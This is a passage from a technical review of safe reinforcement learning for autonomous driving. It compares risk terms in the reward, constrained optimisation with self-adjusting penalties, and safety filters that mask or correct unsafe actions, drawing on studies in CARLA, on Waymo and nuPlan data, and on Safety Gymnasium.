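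The distances between the centres of the two vehicles are x along the road and y across it. The vehicles would touch at distances cₓ and c_y, and rₓ and r_y are the clearances the car should keep. The exponents m and n depend on the situation. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the lengthways exponent is 4 and the sideways exponent is 2, and for oncoming cars these values are swapped. When one car follows another and only the lengthways distance is counted, the penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance.

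The program calculates this penalty twice, with different clearances, and gives each result half the weight. The first calculation uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthways and 0.5 metres sideways, and the second uses clearances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). At 6 m/s, the highest speed in the experiment, the RSS formula for following distance gives a clearance of 7.4 metres behind a car moving at the same speed and 9.7 metres behind a stationary obstacle. Under RSS, the car has to react at this distance, whereas the reward only starts to penalise it for driving closer. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second penalty depends on the time to collision instead, and rises from 0 at seven seconds to its maximum at 0.7 seconds. If several vehicles are nearby, only the riskiest counts.

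Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies in the CARLA simulator to cross intersections that have no traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. They tested the policies at three intersections not used in training. The table compares a reward that covers progress, traffic rules, driving style and comfort with the same reward plus the risk term. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

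| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Off-road exits | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The risk term cut the collision rate by 16 to 24 percentage points, but cars left the road more often. Abouelazm and colleagues regard this as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the drive. The combined rate of both failures fell by 9 to 15 points. This was not simply because the cars drove more slowly, since their average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 m/s at the lowest density and fell from 2.91 to 2.78 m/s at the highest. The experiment is good evidence that, for the same amount of training, a policy learns more from a graded term than from a penalty on impact. It gives little indication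 of how safe such a policy can become, since even the best one crashed in nearly a fifth of its drives.

The risk term still contains clearances and exponents that people chose. Huang and colleagues replace many of these with the output of vision-language models, which process images and text together. During training, one model compares an overhead image of the scene with descriptions of desirable and undesirable situations. When a small detector finds a pedestrian or other critical object, a larger model examines several frames and describes the risk. The program turns both outputs into a reward. The models take 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, but a car has to act within a tenth of a second, so the finished policy drives without them. In CARLA, the average severity of collisions was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the best earlier method of this type. Collisions remained rare even when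 the researchers removed the explicit collision penalty. However, vision-language models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, and these errors would affect the reward.

### What large-scale training achieves

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, Waymo, 2023) was the first large study of a learned safety objective on real driving data. It combined imitation with a reward, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving by humans. The reward had only two terms, one for collisions and one for leaving the road. The policy learns from both the human example and the reward in situations that the recordings cover, and relies on the reward in unfamiliar situations, where there is nothing to imitate.

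Lu and colleagues sorted their test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, but in the hardest ones the combined method had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone. In one scene, where a person is getting out of a double-parked car, the policy trained by imitation drives too close and causes a collision, while the combined policy leaves enough room. The combination also helped with excessive caution. A policy trained on the two safety terms alone, with no reward for progress, tended to slow down to avoid incidents, and in one example it slowed in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

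Self-play uses no human data. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built the Gigaflow system, which simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. Training took ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, or about 10,000 years of driving at this rate. A single policy controls the cars, cyclists and pedestrians (*SHRED*, 2026). These agents all follow the same equations of motion and receive their destinations in the same way. They differ mainly in the variables that the network receives as input, including the weights of the reward terms. The training maps were all synthetic (*TerraZero*, 2026).

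The policy outperformed earlier methods on three independent benchmarks, one of which used recorded traffic with human drivers, although the policy had never seen human driving in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that in long simulated drives it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, which is about 153,000 hours. Sisask and colleagues cite the same result as more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. At that rate, no more than one in 6,500 incidents could be fatal if the policy is to stay within the one fatality per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will accept. This is the strongest evidence for putting safety in the objective, because the designers specified penalties and rewards but never defined a set of safe actions.

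The long drives, however, took place among copies of the same policy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained planners by self-play for 100 billion steps, without varying the reward weights. The planners caused almost no collisions among cars that drove as they did, but caused more among cars that followed a simple conventional driving model. The increase was larger for the planner with the more elaborate reward. The paper describes Gigaflow's random weights as an effective remedy, since they expose the policy to many driving styles, but designers then have to choose the range of weights instead of the weights themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues followed the Gigaflow approach with publicly available software but did not reach its performance.

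Later work has kept the approach with some changes. *SPACeR* rewards the policy for staying close to a large model of human driving, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of recorded human driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map. It cites earlier self-play across thousands of Waymo scenes, in which the cars reached their destinations more than 99 percent of the time with very few collisions. Rowe and colleagues trained two camera-based networks to imitate a self-play policy and compared them with versions of the same designs that had learned from recordings of humans. On a composite driving score, one network reached 38.5, compared with 35.7 for its human-trained version, and the other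 reached 33.2, a gain of 12.5 points over its human-trained version.

Self-play may not be necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic with self-play, in which the same policy also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Averaged over six tests, the results were similar, even though the self-play versions had received twice as many training updates. Both methods learned from rewards in simulation, so the comparison weakens the claim that a safety objective needs self-play, but not the general case for a safety objective.

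### A cost limit as a penalty that adjusts itself

Choosing a collision penalty means deciding how many seconds of delay a crash is worth, which few people would want to put in numbers. Most would find it easier to say how often a crash may happen. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the designer do that. It has the same states, actions and rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a separate cost c that is zero or positive at each step, for example 1 for a collision. The policy must

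maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

while keeping the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below a limit d

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method. It combines the two quantities into one score,

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The difference is that the program changes λ during training:

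1. The policy drives in simulation, and the program records rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the combined score at the current λ.
3. The program compares the average cost with the limit. It raises λ in proportion if the cost is too high and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under the limit.
4. The cycle repeats until the policy and λ settle.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the limit is 0.01 collisions per drive, the collision penalty λ starts at 1, and the program changes λ by ten times the collision rate minus the limit. If the first policy collides in 5 percent of drives, λ rises by 0.4 to 1.4. If the rate then falls to 3 percent, λ rises to 1.6. Once the rate drops to 0.8 percent, λ falls by 0.02, and the policy may drive a little less cautiously. At the end of training, λ is the penalty at which the average cost matches the limit. If the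 designer later changes the reward for progress, the old penalty would be wrong, but λ would adjust automatically in a new training run.

The limit can also apply to danger that comes before a crash. Hu and colleagues limit average fear, so λ rises when the car spends too much time in situations its own model predicts are dangerous. They consider this better than a strict rule at every step because it allows brief moments of higher risk but not constant exposure to it.

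The method has practical weaknesses, several of which appear in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The policy and the multiplier react to each other, and if either changes too fast, they oscillate. λ overshoots, the policy becomes too cautious, λ falls and the collisions return. The method needs a lot of computation when there are many states and actions, and it may adapt slowly when traffic conditions change. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising.

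### Tests on recorded traffic and at an on-ramp

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested five algorithms for constrained problems on recorded traffic from Waymo and the nuPlan dataset, with 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from each. Surrounding vehicles could react to the car. A collision and leaving the road each had a cost of 2. Each algorithm ran with and without a network that predicts how many steps remain until the next violation and passes the prediction to the policy. The table gives the average cost per scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, without and with the predictor. Two of the algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-PID, use a Lagrange multiplier, and in TRPO-PID the multiplier also responds to how quickly the cost is changing.

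| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
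| Recorded human driver | 0.16 | 100% | 0.07 | 100% |

The predictor usually helped on the Waymo scenes, but only P3O improved in cost and success on both datasets. The predictor also made policies more robust to sensor errors. When the researchers added small random errors to the distance measurements, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 without the predictor but stayed below 3 with it.

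These results give some support to the claim that such policies improve with data. The Waymo scenes are more varied, with 85 vehicles on average compared with 52 in nuPlan. A CPO policy with the predictor, trained only on Waymo scenes, had an average cost of 0.86 on nuPlan, compared with 1.33 for the same algorithm trained on nuPlan itself. But PPO-Lagrangian with the predictor did worse after the same transfer, with a cost of 1.61 instead of 1.15.

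All the costs are much higher than those of human drivers. The lowest on the Waymo scenes is seven times the recorded driver's, and the lowest for a policy trained and tested on nuPlan is sixteen times the recorded driver's. These ratios are not ratios of crashes, because the program adds the cost at each step and one long contact may count several times. Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not state their cost limit, so it is unclear from the results whether the algorithms kept to it. The results do show that a limit in the objective does not guarantee a low cost in scenes that the policy has not met before.

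The on-ramp study by Li, Yuan and colleagues compares the same algorithm with and without a multiplier, which makes the multiplier's effect easier to see. The car starts on a ramp 80 metres before a 70-metre merging zone. Twice a second it chooses whether to move left, move right, accelerate, slow down or carry on as before. The cost covers collisions, unnecessary manoeuvres and predicted trouble, such as running out of ramp. Hand-written rules set the cost limit between 0 and 0.1, based on the traffic density and how much risk the user says they accept.

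| Traffic | Average cost, without → with multiplier | Collisions | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High density | 0.44 → 0.23 | 1.0% → 0.3% | 11.6 s → 12.1 s |
| Medium density | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.8% → 0.5% | 11.3 s → 11.5 s |
| Low density | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.5% → 0.5% | 10.8 s → 11.0 s |

The multiplier roughly halved the average cost and lengthened the merge by at most half a second. The difference in collisions is less certain, because each figure comes from 400 drives and the largest improvement is from about four collisions to one. Li and colleagues then added a safety filter that predicts where the car and its neighbours will be and replaces dangerous manoeuvres. The average cost fell to 0.02 at every density, and with a further change to the learning method, the collision rate was 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

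The same study also complicates the case for cost limits, because PPO, a widely used algorithm, had an average cost between 0.01 and 0.03 when trained on the ordinary reward without a cost limit or filter. That is as good as the complete method and far better than the multiplier alone, although PPO learned more slowly and had more collisions in medium and light traffic. In this task, the learning algorithm therefore affected the average cost at least as much as the choice between a penalty and a limit. When the researchers varied the limit in the complete method between 0.001 and 0.1, the average reward barely changed, which supports their view that designers can adjust safety without rebalancing everything else. A limit of 0.01 worked best, while 0.1 made training unstable and 0.001 made it slow.

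### Rare crashes under an average limit

The standing objection, which Oh and colleagues also raise, is that a limit on an average still allows disasters. A limit of one crash per thousand drives allows a policy to crash at every junction of a particular kind, as long as only one drive in a thousand includes such a junction. Because the policy obeys the limit, further training at the same limit would not correct it. Li and colleagues, who use cost limits themselves, acknowledge that methods of this kind have difficulty enforcing hard constraints and that the car may still enter unsafe regions.

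They reply that the limit need not apply to the average. One alternative they suggest is *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst few percent of drives. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a disaster with a cost of 100 and the others cost nothing, the average cost is 0.01, well under a limit of 0.05. But the worst 1 percent, which is 100 drives, has an average cost of 1, far above the limit. Li and colleagues propose this for future work and have not tested it. The drawback is that only the worst 1 percent of training drives contribute to the estimate, and a disaster that never occurs in training does not contribute at all.

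Another reply is to count danger as well as crashes. The costs in the on-ramp study include predicted collisions, and Hu and colleagues include the model's uncertainty in their measure of fear, so a policy can exceed its limit long before a crash. This gives the algorithm far more examples to learn from than crashes alone would, provided the model predicts the danger.

Supporters can also question the standard behind the objection, since the fatality target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use is itself a limit on an average. Any car that drives among people will have some rate of serious accidents, including a car with a safety filter whose assumptions occasionally fail. On this view, the designer has to choose an acceptable rate, and a cost limit at least makes that choice explicit.

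## The case for removing unsafe actions before the policy can take them

Supporters of safety filters do not accept any rate of catastrophic failure above zero. Oh and colleagues argue that engineers should be able to specify a car's operating conditions and guarantee that no drive under those conditions involves a catastrophic failure. A cost limit expresses this guarantee only when the limit is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that making accidents rare enough through the reward alone would require a penalty so large that learning becomes unstable. They conclude that hard limits should be enforced outside the learner.

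On this view, engineers first determine which actions are safe. A separate component blocks all others, and the policy learns only which of the safe ones is best. The car's safety then doesn't depend on how long the policy trained, which situations it met in training or whether the weights in the reward were right. Engineers can inspect the component without understanding the policy's neural network. Oh and colleagues add that engineers need to build the component only once for any number of policies, as long as the definition of failure and the behaviour of the car and its surroundings stay the same.

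### Mobileye's 2016 design

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a double merge to explain their division between a learned part and a fixed planner. In a double merge, cars enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right, and some on each side have to cross to the other. Drivers must negotiate who goes first, and a car that fails to merge in time ends up on the wrong road.

The learned part outputs what the paper calls *Desires*, which are a target speed, a position across the road and a label for every other vehicle. The position is one of seven values, where whole numbers are lane centres and halves are lane boundaries. The label is "give way", "take way" or "offset", which means keeping a distance from the other vehicle's path. With eight other vehicles, there are 45,927 combinations of position and labels for each target speed.

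The policy works through a series of small decisions, which keeps the choice manageable. It decides whether to change lane, and then whether to go, push or stay. For a move from lane 2 to lane 3, "go" sets the position to 3, "push" sets it to 2.5, so that the car drives on the lane marking, and "stay" sets it to 2. The policy then chooses whether to speed up, slow down or keep the same speed, and labels the other vehicles one at a time. Splitting the choice this way also makes learning easier, because the policy can learn to label vehicles from episodes of two or three seconds, while a complete merge takes about 250 steps of a tenth of a second.

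The planner turns the Desires into a trajectory of ten points, spaced a tenth of a second apart:

1. It gives each possible trajectory a cost, which rises with the deviation from the target speed and position and with any conflict with the labels.
2. It rules out every trajectory that leaves the road, or that brings the car close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.
3. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost among those that remain.

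"Give way" means the car should reach the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. If a trajectory arrives 0.2 seconds after it, the cost is 0.3, the shortfall in seconds. "Take way" means arriving at least half a second before the other vehicle, so the same trajectory would cost 0.7. These costs are only preferences. If the policy labels a vehicle "take way" but every trajectory in front of it comes too close, the planner has to choose one behind it, however high its cost. A badly trained policy can therefore make the car miss its exit or annoy other drivers, but it cannot make the planner break a hard constraint.

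The protection depends on the constraints, and the paper's two examples cover only the next second. At 16 m/s, the speed in its double-merge calculation, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.7 seconds and 21 metres to stop. A trajectory could avoid all other road users for that second and still end where a crash is unavoidable. The constraints also rely on a single predicted path for each vehicle. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the same three authors published a year later, addresses both problems.

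Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate human drivers and then improved it by self-play. Two groups of simulated cars took turns learning for ten rounds, with one group's policy fixed while the other learned. The results are videos of merging cars. The test used Mobileye's own software and data. The researchers call it a demonstration and leave a reproducible comparison with other methods to future work. The test shows roughly how the design handles a difficult negotiation, but it contains no evidence that the design prevents crashes better than a penalty would.

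### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter can stop the policy from taking an unsafe action in several ways. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 45 metres from a stationary truck, and its safe accelerations run from −6 to 0.92 m/s². Suppose the policy chooses an acceleration of −6 with 5 percent probability, −3 with 10 percent, 0 with 25 percent, 1.5 with 20 percent and 3 with 40 percent.

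Action masking removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses. The program sets the probabilities of accelerating at 1.5 and 3 m/s² to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 100 percent. The car now has a 12.5 percent chance of braking fully, a 25 percent chance of braking at 3 m/s² and a 62.5 percent chance of holding its speed.

With replacement, the policy chooses first. If it picks an acceleration of 3, the filter replaces that action with one known to be safe, such as a fallback of full braking.

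Projection also corrects the action after the policy chooses it, but it selects the safe action closest to that choice. For example, an acceleration of 3 m/s² becomes 0.92 m/s². The table compares the three methods when the policy would otherwise accelerate at 3 m/s².

| Gap to the truck | Masking: options left | Replacement by full braking | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | −6, −3, 0 | −6 | 0.92 |
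| 40 m | −6, −3 | −6 | −1.9 |
| 35 m | −6 | −6 | −4.9 |

Masking requires the program to check every option at every step, while replacement requires only a check of the chosen action and a working fallback. With this form of replacement, however, the car may brake hard when gentle braking, or none, would be enough. Projection changes the policy's choice as little as possible, but it leaves no margin for error. After accelerating at 0.92 m/s² for half a second, the car in the example is travelling at 20.5 m/s and is 34.9 metres from the truck, which is exactly its stopping distance. Only full braking is still safe, and if the sensors have overestimated the gap by even half a metre, the car will hit the truck.

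*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, suggests that future research try projecting actions to a point some distance inside the safe set, with a margin that the program learns. In the survey's own experiments, replacement worked better than masking or projection, but that ranking may not carry over to traffic. The survey calls for common benchmarks and more research on how the three methods affect learning, and notes that researchers had used masking mainly in grid worlds and games.

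### Masking lane changes on the motorway

An early test of masking on recorded traffic comes from Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. Their policy chooses between changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and continuing in its own. Before each choice, a safety layer tests the options:

1. A program computes the reachable set of each surrounding vehicle, taking into account traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a motorway.
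2. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates possible trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and selects the best one that the car is physically able to follow.
3. The program adds full braking to the end of the trajectory. The car never carries out this braking, which serves only to check that the manoeuvre ends in a state from which the car can stay safe.
4. If the car's path overlaps with the possible positions of another vehicle at any moment, the program masks the manoeuvre.
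5. The policy chooses from the remaining manoeuvres. If there are none, a cruise controller with a proof of safety keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance.

Krasowski and colleagues used 5.1 hours of traffic recorded on German motorways. For each task, they replaced one recorded vehicle with a car controlled by the policy, which had to reach the point where that vehicle had ended up, usually about 12 seconds later. They trained policies with and without the mask on the same reward, which included a penalty of 100 for a crash and a further penalty for driving too close to others. The experiment therefore compares safety penalties alone with the same penalties plus a mask. They tested two kinds of network, one with a memory of earlier steps.

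| Network | Collisions, without → with mask | Destination reached |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.8% → 0.0% | 97.1% → 75.4% |
| With memory | 1.3% → 0.0% | 95.0% → 87.5% |

The mask prevented all collisions that the car would have caused, in both training and tests. However, masked cars reached their destination less often than unmasked ones, by 7.5 percentage points with one network and almost 22 with the other. Krasowski and colleagues call masked and unmasked cars comparable in this respect, which understates the drop for the second network. The masked cars drove at almost the same average speeds as the human drivers.

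Training with the mask needed one million steps instead of three million. However, each step took about 49 times as long because the program had to check every manoeuvre, so training took 16 times as long overall.

The researchers also switched the mask on and off after training. Policies trained with the mask crashed in 23 to 27 percent of the tests when they drove without it. They had never experienced the dangerous situations in which the penalties apply, so they had not learned to avoid them. Policies trained without the mask had no collisions once the researchers added it, and they reached their destination in 87 percent of the tests.

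The zero in the table depends on several assumptions. The recorded vehicles could not react to the car, so the researchers excluded collisions the car did not cause, such as another vehicle driving into its rear. They used a formula for safe following distance both in the reward and to measure violations. It assumes a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at up to 11.5 m/s² by both cars. For two cars at 20 m/s, it requires a gap of 6.4 metres, compared with 23.9 metres for RSS with the values used earlier. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the assumed physical limits of other vehicles are too low, the predictions will miss some of what real drivers do, and the layer will allow unsafe manoeuvres.

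### Learning inside a perfect filter

The lower success rates in that experiment fit a common belief that filters improve safety at the expense of performance. Oh and colleagues prove that this loss is not inevitable. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which meets two conditions:

- Whatever action the policy proposes, the filter carries out a safe one.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter does not change it.

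The second condition makes the filter *least-restrictive*. Here, "safe" refers to Ω\*, the largest set of states in which the car can avoid failure forever. If a policy trains inside such a filter, the car never fails during training, even while the policy still acts at random. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. The best policy it can find, when driving with the same filter, earns as high a return as the best policy that never leaves Ω\*.

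The first claim holds because every drive starts inside Ω\* and every action the filter carries out keeps the car there. To prove the second, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. For the learner, proposing an acceleration of 3 is then an action that results in braking. The filtered problem has fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply to it.

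The third claim needs a comparison between two problems. In one, the policy may propose anything and the filter corrects it. In the other, the policy may choose only safe actions. Suppose that, for the car 45 metres from the truck, the expected return is 2 after full braking, 4 after braking at 3 m/s² and 5 at constant speed. The filter turns accelerations of 1.5 and 3 into full braking, so proposing either of them is worth 2. The best of the five proposals is then worth 5, the same as the best of the three safe actions. In general, the filter can carry out every safe action and nothing else:

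best over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state) ]
= best over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

Here φ(s, a) is the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes a in state s, and V is the value of the state that follows. This equality holds in every state, so the same equation determines the best achievable values in both problems. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal. If a policy's return is slightly below the best in the filtered problem, its return when driving with the filter is below the best by no more than the same amount.

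Full braking, projection and a random safe action all satisfy the two conditions, so the choice among these corrections does not affect the best achievable return. It may still affect how fast the policy learns, which the theorem does not cover.

The assumptions are demanding. Someone has to know Ω\* exactly, which is practical only when a few variables describe the situation. All drives must start inside the set. The reward and the behaviour of the surroundings must not change over time, which rules out self-play, where the other drivers change as they learn. The safety claim would still hold in self-play if the filter allowed for everything those drivers might do. The theorem preserves only the guarantees that an algorithm already has, and the large neural networks used for driving usually have none.

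A filter that protects a smaller set than Ω\* can still keep the car safe, but it limits the policy to the best return available within that smaller set. The lane-changing system has such a filter, which overestimates where other vehicles could go and so masks some safe manoeuvres. The system's lower success rate is therefore consistent with the theorem.

### Tests on a simulated robot

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The vehicle, Car, is a small robot with two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, it drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The robot receives 72 measurements in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute Ω\* exactly. They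 therefore trained a fallback policy to avoid failure as well as possible, along with an estimate of how safe each state is, and used both to build two approximate filters.

The *value-based* filter switches to the fallback when the estimate falls below a threshold. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the robot nearly stops without a failure. A stationary robot is safe because the obstacles do not move.

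The researchers compared these filters with two methods that don't filter actions. One was SAC, a standard algorithm, set up so that a violation ends the run and forfeits all later rewards. The other was CPO, which keeps the expected cost below a limit. They trained each policy five times on each task, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations in training | Return at the end |
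|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None in either task | As high as SAC on Goal, clearly the highest on Circle |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC and CPO | About the same as SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | High on both tasks |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Low on both tasks |

CPO matched the other methods on Goal when it trained for much longer. On Circle, the rollout-based filter also made learning faster. An unfiltered robot often hits the wall when it drives fast near the circle, while the filtered robot spent that time on useful driving. The direct route on Goal is often clear, so the filter saved less time there.

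These results support the claim that a filter need not reduce performance, but the tasks are much easier than driving. Nothing else moves in them, and stopping is always safe, which is not true on a motorway. The violation counts also cover only the task policy's training. They leave out the fallback's earlier training, which took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many. That is acceptable in a simulator but would be a serious problem on a road. The comparison between the two filters is probably the most relevant result for driving. Both used the same fallback, but only the filter that simulated each action's consequences prevented every violation. The other relied on a learned estimate, and its errors let failures through even at the threshold that gave the best results.

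### Actions that are safe by construction

A safety filter has to run whenever the car is moving. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the policy only safe actions to choose from. Each action selects one of several feedback controllers, and that controller calculates the control commands from the vehicle's deviation from its planned path. Before training, the researchers check that every controller keeps this deviation within a fixed limit. If they all do, every choice is safe and the policy can explore freely.

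The test used a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers there. The trained policy flew 40 times, as did versions that made 10, 30 or 100 percent of their choices at random. No flight left the permitted limits, so none incurred the large penalties that the reward still included for doing so. The trained policy earned an average total reward of −1,873 and changed controllers 27 times in a ten-second flight, while the fully random one earned −2,353 and changed controllers 987 times. Poor choices made the flight less efficient but not unsafe, as the method is meant to ensure.

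The proof gives each controller its own set of states that the vehicle will not leave under that controller. A policy that keeps switching needs one set that every controller preserves, and the paper assumes such a set exists without deriving it from the individual sets. This is a weak point because controllers that are each stable on their own can become unstable when a policy switches quickly between them. Tsai and colleagues reduce this risk by making the policy keep each controller for a minimum time.

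They name driving, with certified steering and braking actions, as future work. It will be harder because a car's safe actions depend on the traffic. In the truck example, when the car is at the shortest distance from which it can still stop, full braking is the only safe acceleration. A fixed command such as "accelerate at 1 m/s²" therefore couldn't belong to a set of actions that must be safe in every state. Each action would have to be a controller, such as one that closes up to the car in front and brakes as soon as it reaches the minimum distance.

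### A learned estimate of risk as the boundary

When nobody can compute the safe set, a network can learn to estimate the danger of each action. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, did this for intersections without traffic lights. During training, a program predicts the paths of the car and its neighbours, assuming that the neighbours keep their speed and rate of turn, and assigns a danger score for each predicted collision. Two networks learn to estimate the total score that will follow from an action. The system uses the higher estimate to reduce the chance of underestimating the danger.

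An action counts as acceptable if its estimated cost is at most 0.05. The policy learns with a Lagrange multiplier, a self-adjusting penalty used to enforce cost limits, so most of the actions it proposes should already be acceptable. If one isn't, the program uses an approximate form of projection, changing the steering and acceleration in small steps that lower the estimated cost while staying close to the original action. The adjustment stops when the estimate reaches the threshold or after 50 steps. The car then carries out the adjusted action, even if its estimated cost is still too high.

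In simulated left turns, right turns and straight crossings, with 500 tests for each, the car collided or left the road in 1.6 percent of drives on average. The best of the four comparison methods, which used a Lagrange multiplier without the correction, failed in 12.6 percent, and the worst in 25.9 percent. But Leng and colleagues had also given their system a different network, which uses attention to concentrate on the most relevant vehicles and does not depend on the order in which the program lists them. They tested the two changes separately:

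| Average collision rate | Ordinary network | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Without the risk estimate | 15.2% | 4.3% |
| With the risk estimate | 7.6% | 1.6% |

On its own, the attention network reduced collisions more than the risk estimate did. The risk estimate still removed half of the collisions when added to the ordinary network and more than half when added to the attention network. With the attention network, it raised the share of drives in which the car neither crashed nor arrived within 25 seconds from zero to only 0.5 percent. Part of the benefit comes from the multiplier, which the researchers did not test separately from the correction in this comparison.

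Such a system does not need an exact model of the traffic, but it cannot guarantee safety. Its estimate can be wrong, particularly in situations that are rare in training, and its correction can run out of steps before the estimate falls below the threshold. Because the estimate is an expected cost, the threshold can also let rare disasters through, just as a limit on average cost can. The system did much better than the methods it was compared with, but its 1.6 percent failure rate would be far too high for a real car.

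### Waymo's validation layer

At least one large robotaxi operator has adopted the principle of an independent check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that proposes trajectories and a separate validation layer in the car that verifies them. Waymo (2026) describes this layer as an AI-based system that monitors every proposed trajectory. It calls the layer non-negotiable for expanding a service without human drivers, because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions.

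The term "AI-based" suggests that at least part of Waymo's check is learned, unlike the planner in Mobileye's 2016 design. If so, the check may be closer to the learned filters of Oh, Leng and their colleagues than to a proof. Mobileye's RSS and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field are published rules that define exactly what a check should reject. Waymo's 2025 post describes where its check sits in the system but gives no such rule.

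A check is also less reliable if it depends on the output of the model it is checking. According to the 2025 post, Waymo's model produces a list of objects and a map of the road along with trajectories, and the list and map can be used to validate the trajectories while the car is driving. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, a validation layer that relies only on that list would miss the pedestrian too. NVIDIA reduces this risk by using three separate perception systems.

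According to the same post, Waymo's cars have had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. That result is for the whole system, including several kinds of sensor and a policy trained in simulation with rewards and penalties. Waymo does not report how often the layer rejects a trajectory, or how the cars would perform without it. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale, but the article includes no supporting figures.

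## Whether a safety term makes the policy too cautious

A safety term in the reward changes which action earns the most, but it doesn't remove any action from the car's controls. It can shrink the car's options only by shrinking the effective action set, which is the set of actions the trained policy actually chooses. A safe action is missing from that set if another action always earns more.

Whether a safety term makes a policy too cautious can be tested by comparing it with a policy that has the same terms for progress and comfort but no safety term, and that may use only safe actions. If the policy with the safety term brakes where the other safely carries on, the term has slowed the car unnecessarily. Unused actions alone don't show too much caution, because a policy that picks one acceleration in each situation leaves all the others unused, including safe ones that no sensible driver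 would take.

### One weight, two opposite errors

In the stationary truck example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 45 metres from the truck, and its safe accelerations run from −6 to 0.92 m/s². A policy that maximised only progress within this set would accelerate at 0.92 m/s².

Now let the policy choose freely, with a graded safety term in the reward. The spare stopping distance is the part of the gap that would be left if the car carried out an action for half a second and then braked fully to a stop. The reward rises with acceleration a and falls with every metre by which the spare distance is below 10 metres:

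score = w_p × a − w_s × max(0, 10 − spare distance)

The ratio of the progress weight w_p to the safety weight w_s is how many metres of spare distance the designer would give up for one more m/s² of acceleration.

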